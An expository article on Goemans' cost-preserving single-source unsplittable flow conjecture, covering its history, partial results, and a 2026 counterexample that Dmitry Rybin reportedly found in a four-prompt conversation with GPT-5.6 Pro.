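# The counterexample to the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture found with GPT-5.6 Pro

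## The routing problem and the conjecture about cost

The Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture, in combinatorial optimization, concerns networks in which goods travel from one point to many destinations. According to the conjecture, one can always replace a plan that splits some deliveries among several routes with one that sends each delivery along a single route, costs no more, and overloads no link by more than the size of the largest delivery. Michel Goemans, a mathematician at MIT, proposed it around the start of 2000. On 22 July 2026, the researcher Dmitry Rybin published a counterexample, a network of seven points and nine links found in a four-prompt conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Pro.

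### Deliveries that have to stay whole

In a small example, a warehouse supplies three shops, each of which has ordered 10 tonnes. Trucks can reach each shop by its own toll road, which charges 1 per tonne, or by a free route through a shared hub. If orders can be split, a planner could send half of each order by each route. Every toll road then carries 5 tonnes, the road to the hub carries 15, and the tolls total 15. If each order has to stay together, the planner must choose one route for each shop.

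Freight is a common motivation for the problem, and Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026) start with it in *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture*. Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode (2024) add another motivation in *Integer and Unsplittable Multiflows in Series-Parallel Digraphs*: optical networks, where splitting a data stream over several paths requires special equipment.

A directed network consists of vertices and arcs, which are one-way links between vertices. All deliveries start at one vertex, the source s. The vertices t₁, …, tₖ that receive them are the terminals, and the demand dᵢ is the size of the delivery to tᵢ. A fractional flow can divide each demand dᵢ among several paths from s to tᵢ, in nonnegative amounts that add up to dᵢ. An unsplittable routing sends all of dᵢ along a single path Pᵢ.

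The load of an arc is the total amount that crosses it. Write x(a) for the load of arc a in the fractional flow and y(a) for its load in an unsplittable routing. The second of these is easy to compute:

y(a) = the sum of dᵢ over all terminals whose path Pᵢ contains a.

Each arc a also has a cost c(a) ≥ 0 per unit of flow, so the fractional flow costs Σ c(a)·x(a), summed over all arcs. The cost of an unsplittable routing can instead be summed over terminals, as Skutella (2001) does in *Approximating the single source unsplittable min-cost flow problem*, by multiplying each demand dᵢ by the cost of its path. An arc may also have a capacity u(a), the most flow it is supposed to carry.

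Morell and Skutella (2021), in *Single source unsplittable flows with arc-wise lower and upper bounds*, credit Jon Kleinberg with introducing the single-source unsplittable flow problem in 1996. The problem is hard only because demands cannot be split. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans (1999), in *On the Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Problem*, recall a simple test for the case where they can be. A fractional flow within the capacities exists exactly when, for every set of vertices that excludes the source, the arcs entering the set have enough capacity for the demands inside it. No comparable test is known for demands that must stay whole. Suppose that all demands end at the same vertex and that only two parallel arcs lead there, each with capacity for half the total. Routing every demand whole then requires dividing a list of numbers into two groups of equal sum. This is the Partition problem,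 which is NP-complete, so it has no efficient algorithm unless P equals NP. Researchers therefore allow some overload and ask how much is needed.

### The theorem and Goemans' addition to it

Let D be the largest single demand. Dinitz and colleagues proved that for every fractional flow there is an unsplittable routing with

y(a) ≤ x(a) + D for every arc a.

An unsplittable routing that stays within this limit is called an *allowed routing* here (in the papers, "1-admissible" or "1-good"). By the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem, every fractional flow has an allowed routing. With the three shops, D is 10, so the road to the hub may carry up to 15 + 10 = 25 tonnes, which is enough for two whole orders but not three.

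The 1999 proof gives the slightly sharper bound y(a) < x(a) + D. A disproof is harder under the looser bound, y(a) ≤ x(a) + D, because it allows at least as many routings, and every one of them must cost too much. In *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked Rybin's network with the proof assistant Isabelle and confirmed that it also works under the looser bound.

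Costs do not appear in the theorem at all. Goemans conjectured that one can bring them in for free: for every fractional flow and every choice of unit costs c(a) ≥ 0, there is an unsplittable routing with

y(a) ≤ x(a) + D for every arc a, and Σ c(a)·y(a) ≤ Σ c(a)·x(a).

The problem is hard because a single routing has to meet both conditions. The theorem guarantees a routing that meets the first. The second is easy to meet on its own by sending every demand along the cheapest of the paths that the fractional flow uses for it, but these cheap paths often overlap. In the example, this method sends all three orders through the hub, which costs nothing but puts 30 tonnes on a road with a limit of 25. Sending two orders through the hub and one by toll road is allowed and costs 10, less than the 15 of the divided plan, so Goemans' conjecture holds in this example.

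*Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs* (Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen, 2023) and *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants* (Swamy, Traub and colleagues, 2025) state a stronger version of the conjecture, in which an algorithm can find the routing in polynomial time. A network with no such routing disproves that version too.

A second difference in wording concerns what the overload is measured against. Someone who runs a network cares about capacities, while the formulas above compare y(a) with the fractional load. If the fractional flow respects the capacities, the bound on loads gives the bound on capacities at once, as Swamy and colleagues spell out:

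y(a) ≤ x(a) + D ≤ u(a) + D.

The reverse step fails when the flow leaves unused capacity on an arc. If the road to the hub had a capacity of 100 tonnes, a rule based on capacity would allow 110 tonnes on it, while a rule based on load would allow only 25. The two rules are the same when the flow fills every arc, so that u(a) = x(a) for every arc a. We can assume this by setting each arc's capacity equal to its load. Dinitz and colleagues do this at the start of their algorithm, and Traub and colleagues describe it as a worst-case assumption. The fractional flow in Rybin's network fills every arc, according to Ramos and colleagues, so the network refutes the conjecture under either rule.

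### Mixtures and averages

The reason to believe the conjecture is easiest to see with a single terminal. Let its demand be 10, and let two separate paths lead to it, one that costs 1 per unit and one that costs 4. The fractional flow sends 6 units along the cheap path and 4 along the dear one, and so costs 6·1 + 4·4 = 22. Sending everything along the cheap path costs 10, and sending everything along the dear path costs 40. The mixture is an average of the two, with the divided amounts as weights:

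22 = 0.6·10 + 0.4·40.

The mixture's cost is an average of the costs of the two pure choices, so whatever the prices are, at least one pure choice costs no more than the mixture. Both choices are also allowed, because no arc can carry more than the single demand of 10, and D is 10. The same argument works for any number of paths, so the conjecture is true when there is only one terminal.

With several terminals, the fractional flow is still an average of unsplittable routings. To form this average, a path is chosen for each terminal independently at random, with probabilities proportional to the amounts the flow sends along its paths. The expected load on each arc a is x(a), and the expected cost is the cost of the fractional flow. For the three shops, this gives eight routings with weight 1/8 each, but one of them sends all three orders along the road to the hub, which is not allowed. An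 average that includes forbidden routings doesn't prove that any allowed routing costs no more than the fractional flow, because the forbidden routings may be the only ones that do.

Different weights fix the example: 1/4 for each of the three routings that send two orders through the hub, and 1/4 for the routing that sends all orders by toll road. For each shop, the routings that send its order through the hub have total weight 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, as in the divided plan, and all four routings are allowed. So whatever the tolls, at least one of the four costs no more than the divided plan.

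This suggests a form of the conjecture in which costs do not occur. On an acyclic network, meaning one where no route leads back to a vertex it has left, every fractional flow is a weighted average of allowed routings:

x(a) = λ₁·y₁(a) + … + λₘ·yₘ(a) for every arc a,

where y₁, …, yₘ are the loads of allowed routings and the weights λ₁, …, λₘ are non-negative and add up to 1. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues state Goemans' conjecture this way and note that it is equivalent to the version with costs.

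One half of the equivalence follows from the averaging argument again. Multiplying the equation by c(a) and adding over all arcs shows that the cost of the fractional flow is the weighted average of the costs of y₁, …, yₘ, so at least one yᵢ costs no more than the fractional flow. Morell and Skutella use the same step to find a routing of no higher cost for a special class of demands.

The other half runs through geometry. Suppose that some fractional flow is not a weighted average of allowed routings. Treat a list of loads as a point in a space with one coordinate for each arc. There are only finitely many allowed routings, and their weighted averages fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The fractional flow is a point outside it, so a flat plane separates the two. Written out, the plane is a set of numbers w(a), one for each arc, such that

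Σ w(a)·y(a) > Σ w(a)·x(a) for every allowed routing.

If none of the numbers w(a) is negative, they can serve as unit costs, and every allowed routing then costs more than the fractional flow. If some are negative, they can be shifted. Because the network is acyclic, its vertices can be numbered so that every arc runs from a lower number to a higher one. Let M be at least as large as the absolute value of every w(a). Adding M·(q − p) to the unit cost of each arc from vertex p to vertex q makes all the unit costs non-negative. Along any path from s to tᵢ, the added amounts sum to M times the difference between the numbers of tᵢ and s. The cost of every flow that meets the same demands therefore rises by the same amount, and the gap between the allowed routings and the fractional flow does not change. Afrasyab (2026), in *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*,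 uses a shift of this kind to obtain non-negative costs for a family of networks modelled on Rybin's.

The version of the conjecture with costs can be restricted to acyclic networks without loss of generality. Swamy and colleagues explain that one can cancel any flow around a cycle and then delete the arcs that carry no flow. This doesn't increase the load on any arc or the cost, so any routing that satisfies the conjecture for the reduced flow also satisfies it for the original one.

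### What a disproof has to supply

A counterexample consists of a graph, the demands, a fractional flow and the unit costs, together with a proof that every allowed routing costs more than the flow. A plausible candidate can easily fail at the proof, since a single allowed routing that costs no more than the flow refutes it. The proof must also cover routes the designer didn't intend. Wherever two paths meet, the beginning of one can join the end of the other, so Afrasyab insists that a sound check derive all paths from the list of arcs instead of relying on a short list of intended ones. The number of unsplittable routings is the product of the numbers of paths to each terminal, so each additional terminal with two paths doubles it. Rybin's network has three such terminals and only eight routings.

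The graph, the demands and the fractional flow determine whether any costs can produce a counterexample. If the flow lies outside the polytope of allowed routings, a plane separating the two gives such costs. If the flow lies inside, no costs will work. Ge and colleagues base their later analysis of Rybin's network on this observation.

### Whose conjecture it is, and how old

Yefim Dinitz, Naveen Garg and Michel Goemans proved the theorem, which still stands. Goemans alone made the conjecture about cost. To date it, Ge and colleagues cite Salazar and Skutella's *Single-source k-splittable min-cost flows* (2009), which attributes it to a personal communication from Goemans in January 2000. Skutella had already reported the conjecture in print, with the same date, in the closing remarks of his article on the problem with costs, which the journal *Mathematical Programming* received in August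 2000. In that article, he thanks Goemans for pointing it out.

The conjecture was therefore twenty-six and a half years old when it was disproved. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues were about right when they called it 25 years old in December 2024. Nikitas (2026), in the HuffPost Greece article *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών*, rounds its age up to "30 years" in the headline. The article also attaches all three names to the conjecture, as Rybin did in the first prompt to GPT-5.6 Pro. The press has kept using that name, even though two of the three people did not make the conjecture.

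## Results and examples before July 2026

The proof of the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem is an algorithm, and the rule it uses to limit the overload also stops it from controlling the cost. The obvious approach to Goemans' conjecture, adding costs to that proof, therefore fails. Researchers found several other ways to turn a fractional flow into an unsplittable routing while keeping the cost down, but these work only for special demands or special networks, or allow a larger overload.

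### The algorithm of 1999

Dinitz and colleagues construct the routing backwards. Their algorithm starts from a fractional flow on an acyclic network and moves the terminals step by step towards the source s. If an arc from v to tᵢ carries at least dᵢ, enough for the whole delivery, the algorithm moves the terminal back to v, subtracts dᵢ from the flow on the arc, and deletes the arc if no flow remains. When all terminals have reached s, the path of each delivery is the route its terminal took, in reverse.

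Terminals soon get stuck, because the flow is split and often no single arc carries a terminal's whole demand. To free them, the algorithm shifts flow around an alternating cycle. In *Unsplittable Transshipments*, Debgupta, Morell and Skutella (2026) give a short modern account of how it finds this cycle. The algorithm starts at any vertex and follows arcs forwards until it reaches a vertex with no outgoing arc, where there must be a terminal. It then follows a different incoming arc backwards, and keeps going backwards until it reaches a vertex with another outgoing arc. From there it goes forwards again, repeating these steps until it returns to a vertex it has already visited.

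The algorithm then lowers the flow on the forward arcs of the cycle and raises it by the same amount on the backward arcs, which leaves the net flow into every vertex unchanged. The shift ends when a forward arc is empty, or when the flow on a backward arc reaches the demand of a terminal at its end, and that terminal can then move. Each shift removes at least one arc, so there are at most as many shifts as arcs.

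The bound on the overload comes from a restriction on which arcs can gain flow. An arc is *singular* if neither its end vertex nor any vertex reachable from it has more than one outgoing arc. All backward arcs of an alternating cycle are singular, and once an arc is singular, it stays singular until the algorithm deletes it. A terminal may cross a singular arc only if the flow on the arc equals the terminal's demand, so the crossing empties the arc and removes it.

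The flow on an arc a starts at its original load x(a) and never rises until the arc becomes singular, so the terminals that cross the arc before then have a total demand of at most x(a). After that, at most one more terminal can cross it, with a demand of at most D. The final load is therefore at most x(a) + D, and a closer analysis shows that it is strictly less. Dinitz and colleagues also use the argument to prove a stronger result, that the demands of all but one of the terminals crossing any arc a add up to less than x(a).

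The algorithm can double the cost in the example of the three shops from the previous section, where the divided plan sends half of each order by toll road and half through the hub. Suppose it picks the cycle that runs forwards from the warehouse through the hub to the first shop, then backwards along that shop's toll road. It then moves 5 tonnes from the free route to the toll road, which now carries the whole order of 10 tonnes. If it picks the corresponding cycles for the other two shops, all three orders end up on toll roads. This routing is allowed, but it costs 30, compared with 15 for the divided plan.

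Running the same cycles in the opposite direction would move every order to the free route, but it would also put 30 tonnes on a road with a limit of 25. The algorithm's rules forbid this direction because the road to the hub is not singular while the hub supplies more than one shop. Shifting flow around a cycle in one direction raises the cost by as much as the same shift in the other direction lowers it. An algorithm that could always choose the direction would therefore never have to raise the cost, but this one generally cannot choose.

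The algorithm can often choose between several cycles, and other choices in the example lead to a low-cost routing. In *Unsplittable Flows*, a student project for an MIT algorithms course, Cho and Wein suggest looking for alternating cycles that do not raise the cost, but they did not have time to try this.

### Why the allowance cannot be smaller than D

Dinitz and colleagues also showed that their bound is essentially the best possible. In their example, every arc has capacity 1. Arcs lead from the source to q vertices, each of which has a terminal with demand 1 − 1/q. Another arc leads from each of these vertices to a final terminal with demand 1.

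The q smaller deliveries have only one path each. They leave 1/q of the capacity free on each arc out of the source, and the fractional flow uses this remainder to send the last delivery in q equal parts. An unsplittable routing must send it whole over one of these arcs, whose load is then

(1 − 1/q) + 1 = 2 − 1/q,

which exceeds the capacity by 1 − 1/q. For q = 4 the excess is 0.75, and for q = 100 it is 0.99. Since D = 1 here, an allowance of 0.98·D fails for q = 100, and any other allowance below D fails once q is large enough.

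This does not refute the claim about cost. Only the last delivery has a choice of path, and all q choices are allowed, so the averaging argument for a single terminal applies. The same argument works in any network where only one delivery has a choice, so a counterexample to Goemans' conjecture needs at least two deliveries with a choice, and some combination of their choices must overload an arc.

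### Two cases older than the conjecture

When Goemans made his conjecture, older results had already settled it in two cases. In one, all demands are equal. We can choose the unit so that each demand is 1, and an unsplittable routing is then a flow whose loads are whole numbers. Morell and Skutella recall the classical theorem that covers this case: if the demands are whole numbers, every fractional flow is a weighted average of whole-number flows in which each load is x(a) rounded up or down.

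The theorem has a short proof. At every vertex, the difference between inflow and outflow is a whole number, so no vertex touches exactly one arc with a fractional load. The arcs with fractional loads must therefore contain a cycle, if we ignore their directions. We push flow around this cycle one way until some load becomes a whole number, then start again from the original flow and push the other way. The original flow is a weighted average of the two results, and each result has fewer fractional loads. Repeating this gives whole-number flows whose weighted average is the original flow, so at least one of them costs no more than the original. No load passes a whole number along the way, so all these routings are allowed when D = 1. The three shops, which all order 10 tonnes, belong to this case.

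The other case comes from scheduling, where David Shmoys and Éva Tardos published a method in 1993 for assigning jobs to machines at limited cost. Cho and Wein explain how this method proves Goemans' conjecture for networks with two layers, in which arcs run from the source to the machines and from the machines to the jobs. Each job is a terminal, its demand is its processing time, and the load on the arc to a machine is how long that machine is busy. A fractional flow divides jobs among machines.

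For each machine, the pieces of jobs that the flow assigns to it fill bins one after another, with the longest job first. Each bin has room for fractions that add up to 1. In Cho and Wein's example, a machine has 0.5 of job a, 0.8 of b, 0.5 of c and 0.9 of d. The first bin receives 0.5 of a and 0.5 of b. The second receives the other 0.3 of b, the 0.5 of c and 0.2 of d, and the third receives the remaining 0.7 of d.

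The next step assigns each job to one of the bins that contain a piece of it, with at most one job per bin. This is a matching problem between jobs and bins, and the pieces are a fractional solution to it. Such problems always have a whole solution that costs no more than a given fractional one, so the assignment need not raise the cost. The job chosen from any bin after the first is no longer than any job with a piece in the previous bin, so it takes at most as much time as the pieces in that bin did together. The machine's load therefore rises by at most D, which is the most that the job from the first bin can add.

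Dinitz and colleagues presented their theorem as a generalisation to all networks of this bound on the load and an earlier one by Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos. The generalisation lost the control of cost, which Goemans' conjecture would have restored.

### Demands that divide one another

Skutella made the first progress on the conjecture, in the same article that put it into print. He proved it on any network for demands that are multiples of one another, such as 3, 6 and 12. Debgupta and colleagues give part of the credit to Kolliopoulos and Stein, whose method of shifting flow Skutella developed further.

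The proof rounds the flow in stages, starting with the smallest demand. With demands 3, 6 and 12, the first step is to write the fractional flow as a weighted average of flows whose loads are all multiples of 3. By the theorem on whole-number flows, this changes each load by less than 3. In each new flow, the delivery of size 3 can take any path that carries flow, because every arc on it carries at least 3. The delivery is assigned one such path and removed from the problem.

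The demands that remain are multiples of 6, so the same theorem allows an average over flows in multiples of 6. Each load is already a multiple of 3, so it changes by at most 3. Now fix a path for the delivery of size 6 and pass to multiples of 12, which changes the loads by at most 6 more. Altogether the load on an arc changes by less than

3 + 3 + 6 = 12 = D.

When each demand divides the next larger one, the changes add up to D in the same way. Every stage is a weighted average, so at least one of the final routings costs no more than the original flow. A counterexample to the conjecture must therefore have two demands where neither is a multiple of the other.

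For arbitrary demands, Skutella obtained the first guarantees that keep to a fixed limit on cost. Previous techniques had exceeded the budget as well as the capacities. His approach is to reduce the problem to demands that divide one another. Round each demand down to the smallest demand times a power of two, which never takes away as much as half of it, and remove the surplus flow from the most expensive paths. Then apply the theorem for demands that divide one another, and finally send the original demands along the paths it gives. The cost stays within that of the fractional flow, since each delivery's surplus came off paths at least as expensive as the one it now uses. The loads can nearly double, which leads to the bound

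y(a) ≤ 2·x(a) + D.

If every arc has a capacity of at least D, this limits the flow on each arc to three times its capacity, whereas Goemans' conjecture would have limited it to twice. When capacities can be smaller than D, the factors are larger. In *New algorithms for the minimum-cost single-source unsplittable flow problem*, Peng, Tan and Yang give 3 + 2√2, about 5.8, as the best known factor for the general problem without extra cost. They call it an outstanding open question whether a factor of 2 is possible.

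### Giving up part of the problem

In 2007, Maren Martens, Fernanda Salazar and Martin Skutella kept both the overload bound and the weighted average but allowed the demands to change. As Traub and colleagues describe the result, every fractional flow is a weighted average of unsplittable routings in which each demand may differ from the original by a factor of at most 2, while the average amount sent to each terminal equals its original demand. For example, a shop that ordered 10 tonnes might get 8 tonnes in routings with total weight 3/4 and 16 tonnes in the others, since 0.75·8 + 0.25·16 = 10. If every routing met the original demands exactly, the result would be Goemans' conjecture. Preliminary computations with the 2007 algorithm also supported the conjecture.

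Kolliopoulos showed in 2005 that the factor of 2 is possible without extra cost if each delivery may use two paths. *Single-source k-splittable min-cost flows* extended this work in 2009 to deliveries that may use up to k paths, with the open question about cost as its stated motivation. None of this work settled whether whole deliveries of the original size could meet both conditions.

### Where the proof for two layers breaks down

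Cho and Wein tried to extend the method of Shmoys and Tardos by one layer, to networks with three layers. In these networks, a path from the source to a terminal crosses two arcs, instead of one, that several deliveries can share. Each delivery therefore needs a place in a bin on both arcs. Cho and Wein call a path together with its two places a fork. The task is to choose one fork for each terminal so that no two deliveries take the same place.

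The proof for two layers uses the fact that, for any fractional matching, some whole matching costs no more. This is false for forks. Cho and Wein's example has two terminals. The first has a cheap fork and a very expensive one, and the cheap fork conflicts with each of the second terminal's three forks, so every whole solution has to use the expensive fork. A fractional solution can give weight 1/3 to each of the second terminal's forks, which leaves enough room to send a third of the first terminal's delivery by the cheap fork. This fractional solution costs much less than any whole solution.

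This example does not refute Goemans' conjecture for three layers, because the system of forks does not come from an actual network. Cho and Wein saw that the method might still work if it used the structure of real networks. But they then proved that a method fails in general if it first decides how the fractional flow divides each delivery among paths and then chooses one of these paths for each delivery.

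Their proof uses a network with two terminals, each with demand 1. The fractional flow sends a third of each terminal's demand along each of three separate paths, and every path to one terminal shares an arc with every path to the other. The load on any arc is at most 2/3, so an allowed routing can put at most 5/3 on it. Sending each terminal's whole demand along one of its three paths puts a load of 2 on a shared arc, which exceeds this limit. The Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem still guarantees an allowed routing, but that routing has to combine pieces of different paths. Cho and Wein say that Goemans already knew of this obstacle, but that they found no published proof.

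Traub and colleagues give an example in which the overload grows without limit as the number of terminals increases. Each of n terminals has demand 2 and two paths that carry 1 unit each. For every combination of one path per terminal, the network contains an arc that lies on exactly those n paths. The fractional load on this arc is n, but a routing that uses the combination puts a load of 2n on it. The overload is therefore (n/2)·D, or 1.5·D with three terminals. A successful method has to choose carefully how it divides the flow into paths, or avoid fixing the paths in advance, as the 1999 algorithm does.

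Both examples refute statements stronger than Goemans' conjecture, and neither involves costs. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues give another such example, with three equal deliveries. Its total loads are a weighted average of whole-number flows that round each load up or down, but the separate flows of the three deliveries are not such an average. The later theorems therefore cover only total loads.

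### Bounds from below

After 2020, most of the progress came from asking for more. Morell and Skutella considered routings that do not leave any arc much emptier than before, and proved that every fractional flow on an acyclic network has an unsplittable routing with

y(a) ≥ x(a) − D for every arc a.

Morell and Skutella also found a one-page proof of the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem, which starts from an arbitrary unsplittable routing and repairs it. Suppose no arc on some path from the source to a vertex v carries more than its fractional load. Any delivery that passes through v can then switch to this path between the source and v, and the load on each arc of the path will exceed its fractional load by at most the size of that delivery. They show that a sequence of such switches always leads to an allowed routing. Their bound on the number of switches is exponential in the size of the network,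 but they conjecture that far fewer are enough.

When demands divide one another, they proved both bounds together with the control of cost. The staged rounding above already gives this, since it limits changes in both directions. For arbitrary demands, they proved the weaker pair of bounds

x(a)/2 − D ≤ y(a) ≤ 2·x(a) + D.

They then made two conjectures about acyclic networks. According to the weaker one, every fractional flow has an unsplittable routing with

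x(a) − D ≤ y(a) ≤ x(a) + D for every arc a.

The stronger conjecture adds that, for any given costs, some routing within these bounds costs no more than the fractional flow. It implies Goemans' conjecture, so Rybin's network refutes it as well. Lars Rohwedder pointed out to Morell and Skutella that the weaker conjecture has a use in scheduling. An efficient way to find the routing would give an assignment of jobs to machines in which the longest time between a job's release and its completion is at most three times the optimum. Traub and colleagues showed that the restriction to acyclic networks is necessary, since no fixed multiple of D is enough for the two-sided bounds on networks with cycles.

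Morell and Skutella gave an example in which the 1999 algorithm misses the lower bound by an arbitrarily large amount, and they concluded that its techniques could not handle lower bounds. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues later noted that the algorithm can handle them if it pushes flow around its cycles in the reverse direction. The original direction guarantees the upper bound, and the reverse direction guarantees the lower bound. A version that always took the lower-cost direction would have to switch between the two, so neither argument would apply.

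### Planar and series-parallel networks

In 2023, Traub and colleagues proved the weaker conjecture of Morell and Skutella for acyclic planar networks, which are those one can draw on paper without crossing arcs. With costs, they proved a version in which the allowance is twice as large: for every fractional flow on such a network, there is an unsplittable routing that costs no more and satisfies

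x(a) − 2D ≤ y(a) ≤ x(a) + 2D for every arc a.

They divide the flow into paths that do not cross one another, number these paths in the order in which they leave the source, and then select one path for each terminal. In a planar network, the paths that use a given arc form a block of consecutive numbers, though sometimes only after one adds or removes all the paths to some terminal. This does not change how far the selection deviates from the fractional flow, because any selection sends the terminal's full demand along exactly one of these paths. It is therefore enough to keep the deviation small on every block, and a simple greedy procedure keeps it within D.

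To control the cost, Traub and colleagues first treat the case in which each terminal has two paths, each carrying half of its demand. Every selection then has an opposite, which takes the other path for each terminal. If a selection puts an arc 3 units above its fractional load, the opposite selection puts it 3 units below, so either both selections satisfy the two-sided bound or neither does. The fractional flow is the average of the two selections, so the cheaper one costs no more than the flow. The general case reduces to this one by repeated rounding, which doubles the allowance to 2D.

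Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues achieved the full bound with costs in December 2024, for series-parallel networks. A single arc is a network of this type, and so is anything one can build by joining two smaller ones end to end or side by side. They proved that the total loads of any fractional flow on such a network are a weighted average of the loads of unsplittable routings with

x(a) − D < y(a) < x(a) + D for every arc a.

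The result holds even if each delivery has its own starting point. It confirms both Goemans' conjecture and the stronger conjecture of Morell and Skutella for these networks, and the paper describes it as the first proof for a non-trivial class of networks.

The proof depends on trades between deliveries. Suppose two deliveries each send some flow through both of two parallel parts of the network. One delivery can move some of its flow from the left part to the right while the other moves the same amount from right to left, leaving every load unchanged. Such trades can be repeated until at most one delivery is divided between the two parts and at most two deliveries pass through any component in fractional amounts. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues call the result an almost unsplittable flow. This flow is fairly easy to write as a weighted average of routings that deviate by at most 2D,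 and a more elaborate argument reduces this bound to D. The trades depend on the shape of the network, because flow that passes through either parallel part comes out at the same vertex. In a general network, two deliveries that meet at one vertex may never meet again, so such a trade may be impossible.

### From two-sided bounds to costs

The planar proof used both upper and lower bounds on the arc loads to control the cost. Swamy and colleagues showed in 2025 that this approach works on every acyclic network. If the weaker conjecture of Morell and Skutella is true in its algorithmic form, then for any fractional flow x and any costs, one can efficiently find an unsplittable routing that costs no more than x and has a load within 2D of x(a) on every arc a.

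The method first finds the minimum-cost fractional flow x* among those whose load on every arc a is within D of x(a). It then deletes all arcs that x* does not use and applies the conjecture to x*. This gives an unsplittable routing y whose loads are within D of those of x*, and therefore within 2D of those of x.

It remains to see why y costs no more than x. Suppose that it costs more, and consider the flow

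x* + δ·(x − y)

for a small positive number δ. No load in it is negative, because y uses only arcs on which x* is positive. It meets all the demands, since x and y meet the same ones. Its difference from x is

(1 − δ)·(x* − x) + δ·(x* − y),

and both brackets are at most D in absolute value on every arc, so the new flow is also within D of x. But it costs less than x*, by δ times the difference in cost between y and x. This contradicts the choice of x* as the cheapest such flow.

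Searching in a narrower range around x gives a tighter bound on the loads but a looser bound on the cost. For any λ with 0 < λ ≤ 1, the same conjecture would give a routing that costs at most 1/λ times as much as x, with loads within (1 + λ)·D of the fractional ones. With λ = 1/2, the cost would be at most twice that of x and the loads would deviate by at most 1.5·D.

All of this depends on an unproved conjecture. Swamy and colleagues wrote that without the conjecture, it remained "wide open" whether Goemans' claim holds for some fixed multiple of D, and that proving even this would be a breakthrough. So in late 2025, nobody could rule out that controlling cost on general networks requires an overload of 10D or 100D.

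### What nobody had found by early 2026

A related problem, ring loading, gave some reason to doubt Goemans' conjecture. In ring loading, the network is a single undirected cycle, and each delivery has its own start and end and can travel either way round. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Skutella that some instances require an overload of at least 1.1·D, even without costs. The best general upper bound, by Däubel, is 1.3·D. Skutella's examples do not carry over to Goemans' conjecture, because their deliveries do not share a source.

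Almost all published work on the conjecture is an attempt to prove it or something close to it. Traub and colleagues called their planar theorems "a further positive sign" for Goemans' conjecture and its two relatives. In February 2026, Debgupta and colleagues extended the 1999 theorem to networks with several sources, where a terminal may receive flow from more than one source, along one path from each. They still listed combining upper and lower bounds as an open problem, even for a single source, and proposed extending the known results on cost to their new problem.

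None of these papers reports a computer search for a counterexample. The experiments they mention tested algorithms. Du and Kolliopoulos, for example, implemented and compared several methods for finding unsplittable routings. The papers' counterexamples all disprove stronger or different statements, such as those about fixed paths, networks with cycles, or rings.

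## The search with GPT-5.6 Pro in July 2026

In July 2026, Dmitry Rybin asked GPT-5.6 Pro for a counterexample to Goemans' conjecture itself. Nikitas reports that Rybin had already spent many weeks trying to solve the problem himself.

Rybin studied pure mathematics at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow and won a Grand First Prize at the 2019 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. For his doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, he worked on machine learning for combinatorial optimization, the conjecture's field. Before this search, he had used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward, to find a way to multiply a matrix by its own transpose with about 10% fewer operations. He had also used GPT-5 to prove a theorem on matrix multiplication. By July 2026 he had finished his doctorate and co-founded an AI company, Autokernel.

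On 22 July, Rybin announced on X that the conjecture was false. He showed the network and said that the fractional flow costs 58, while every unsplittable routing that overloads no arc by more than 15 costs at least 60. He also linked to his whole conversation with the model. The formal check of the network by Ramos and colleagues is dated the same day.

### Four prompts

Rybin typed 58 words in total. The model reasoned for about 5.4 hours, according to times Ge and colleagues took from the public transcript.

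| Round | What Rybin asked for | Words | Minutes of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A "structured counterexample" for general, non-planar networks | 22 | 53 |
| 2 | More research, leading to a complete counterexample that depends on no unproved assumption | 9 | 89 |
| 3 | A further search, with a clear strategy based on the structure of the problem | 15 | 94 |
| 4 | An end to partial results, and a complete counterexample | 12 | 88 |

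Rybin named the conjecture but did not state it, and he suggested no network to start from. He narrowed the task by asking only for a disproof, while most researchers had been trying to prove the conjecture, and by directing the model away from planar networks, where Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen had obtained their positive results. After that, he contributed mainly by repeatedly rejecting incomplete answers.

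In *You Should Do a Breakthrough*, an essay from the following day, Zucker argues that Rybin needed no meaningful knowledge from his doctorate to write these prompts. Zucker concedes that Rybin's background probably helped him pick the problem, but argues that anyone who could pay for the computing could try the same with any open problem. Zucker's other example is Matty Hempstead, a computer science graduate who gave the same model a web page of open conjectures, told it to choose one and refute it, and took a nap. Hempstead then announced a counterexample to a graph theory conjecture that had been open for about 22 years.

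The two cases support Zucker's point that the prompts need little expertise. They don't show how often such requests fail, because people have less reason to announce a failure. Rybin's conversation would have counted as a failure if he had stopped after three rounds.

### Gadgets and unplanned paths

In the first round, the model mostly tried to build a counterexample by joining gadgets into a complete network. The gadgets were small pieces of network that it designed to force conflicts between a few chosen paths.

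To test a candidate, the model fixed a network, the demands and a fractional flow, and checked whether the flow was a weighted average of allowed routings. It therefore did not have to guess costs while searching.

The model reported 7,248 tests on small layered networks and 378 on larger acyclic networks that it generated at random. None gave a counterexample. But each test covers only one combination of network, demands and flow, so a network that passes with one choice of demands and flow may still refute the conjecture with another.

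The main difficulty was that joining the model's gadgets created hybrid paths, which start along one intended path and end along another. These paths can avoid the conflict that a gadget is supposed to force.

A small invented example shows how this happens. A warehouse sends out two deliveries of 10 tonnes each. The first can take a toll road, which costs 1 per tonne, or a free route along one stretch of road, A, and then another, B. The second can take either A or B, both of which are free.

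The divided plan sends 4 tonnes of the first delivery along its free route and 6 by toll road, so it costs 6. It sends half of the second delivery along A and half along B. A and B each carry 4 + 5 = 9 tonnes, and since D is 10, an allowed routing may put up to 19 tonnes on each. If the whole first delivery takes its free route, it shares either A or B with the second delivery, and that stretch carries 20 tonnes. The first delivery therefore seems to need the toll road, at a cost of 10, and the example looks like a counterexample.

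But the second delivery can reach B without passing along A, so the first delivery can do the same. The first delivery goes straight to B while the second takes A. No road then carries more than 10 tonnes, which is always allowed when D is 10, and nobody pays a toll.

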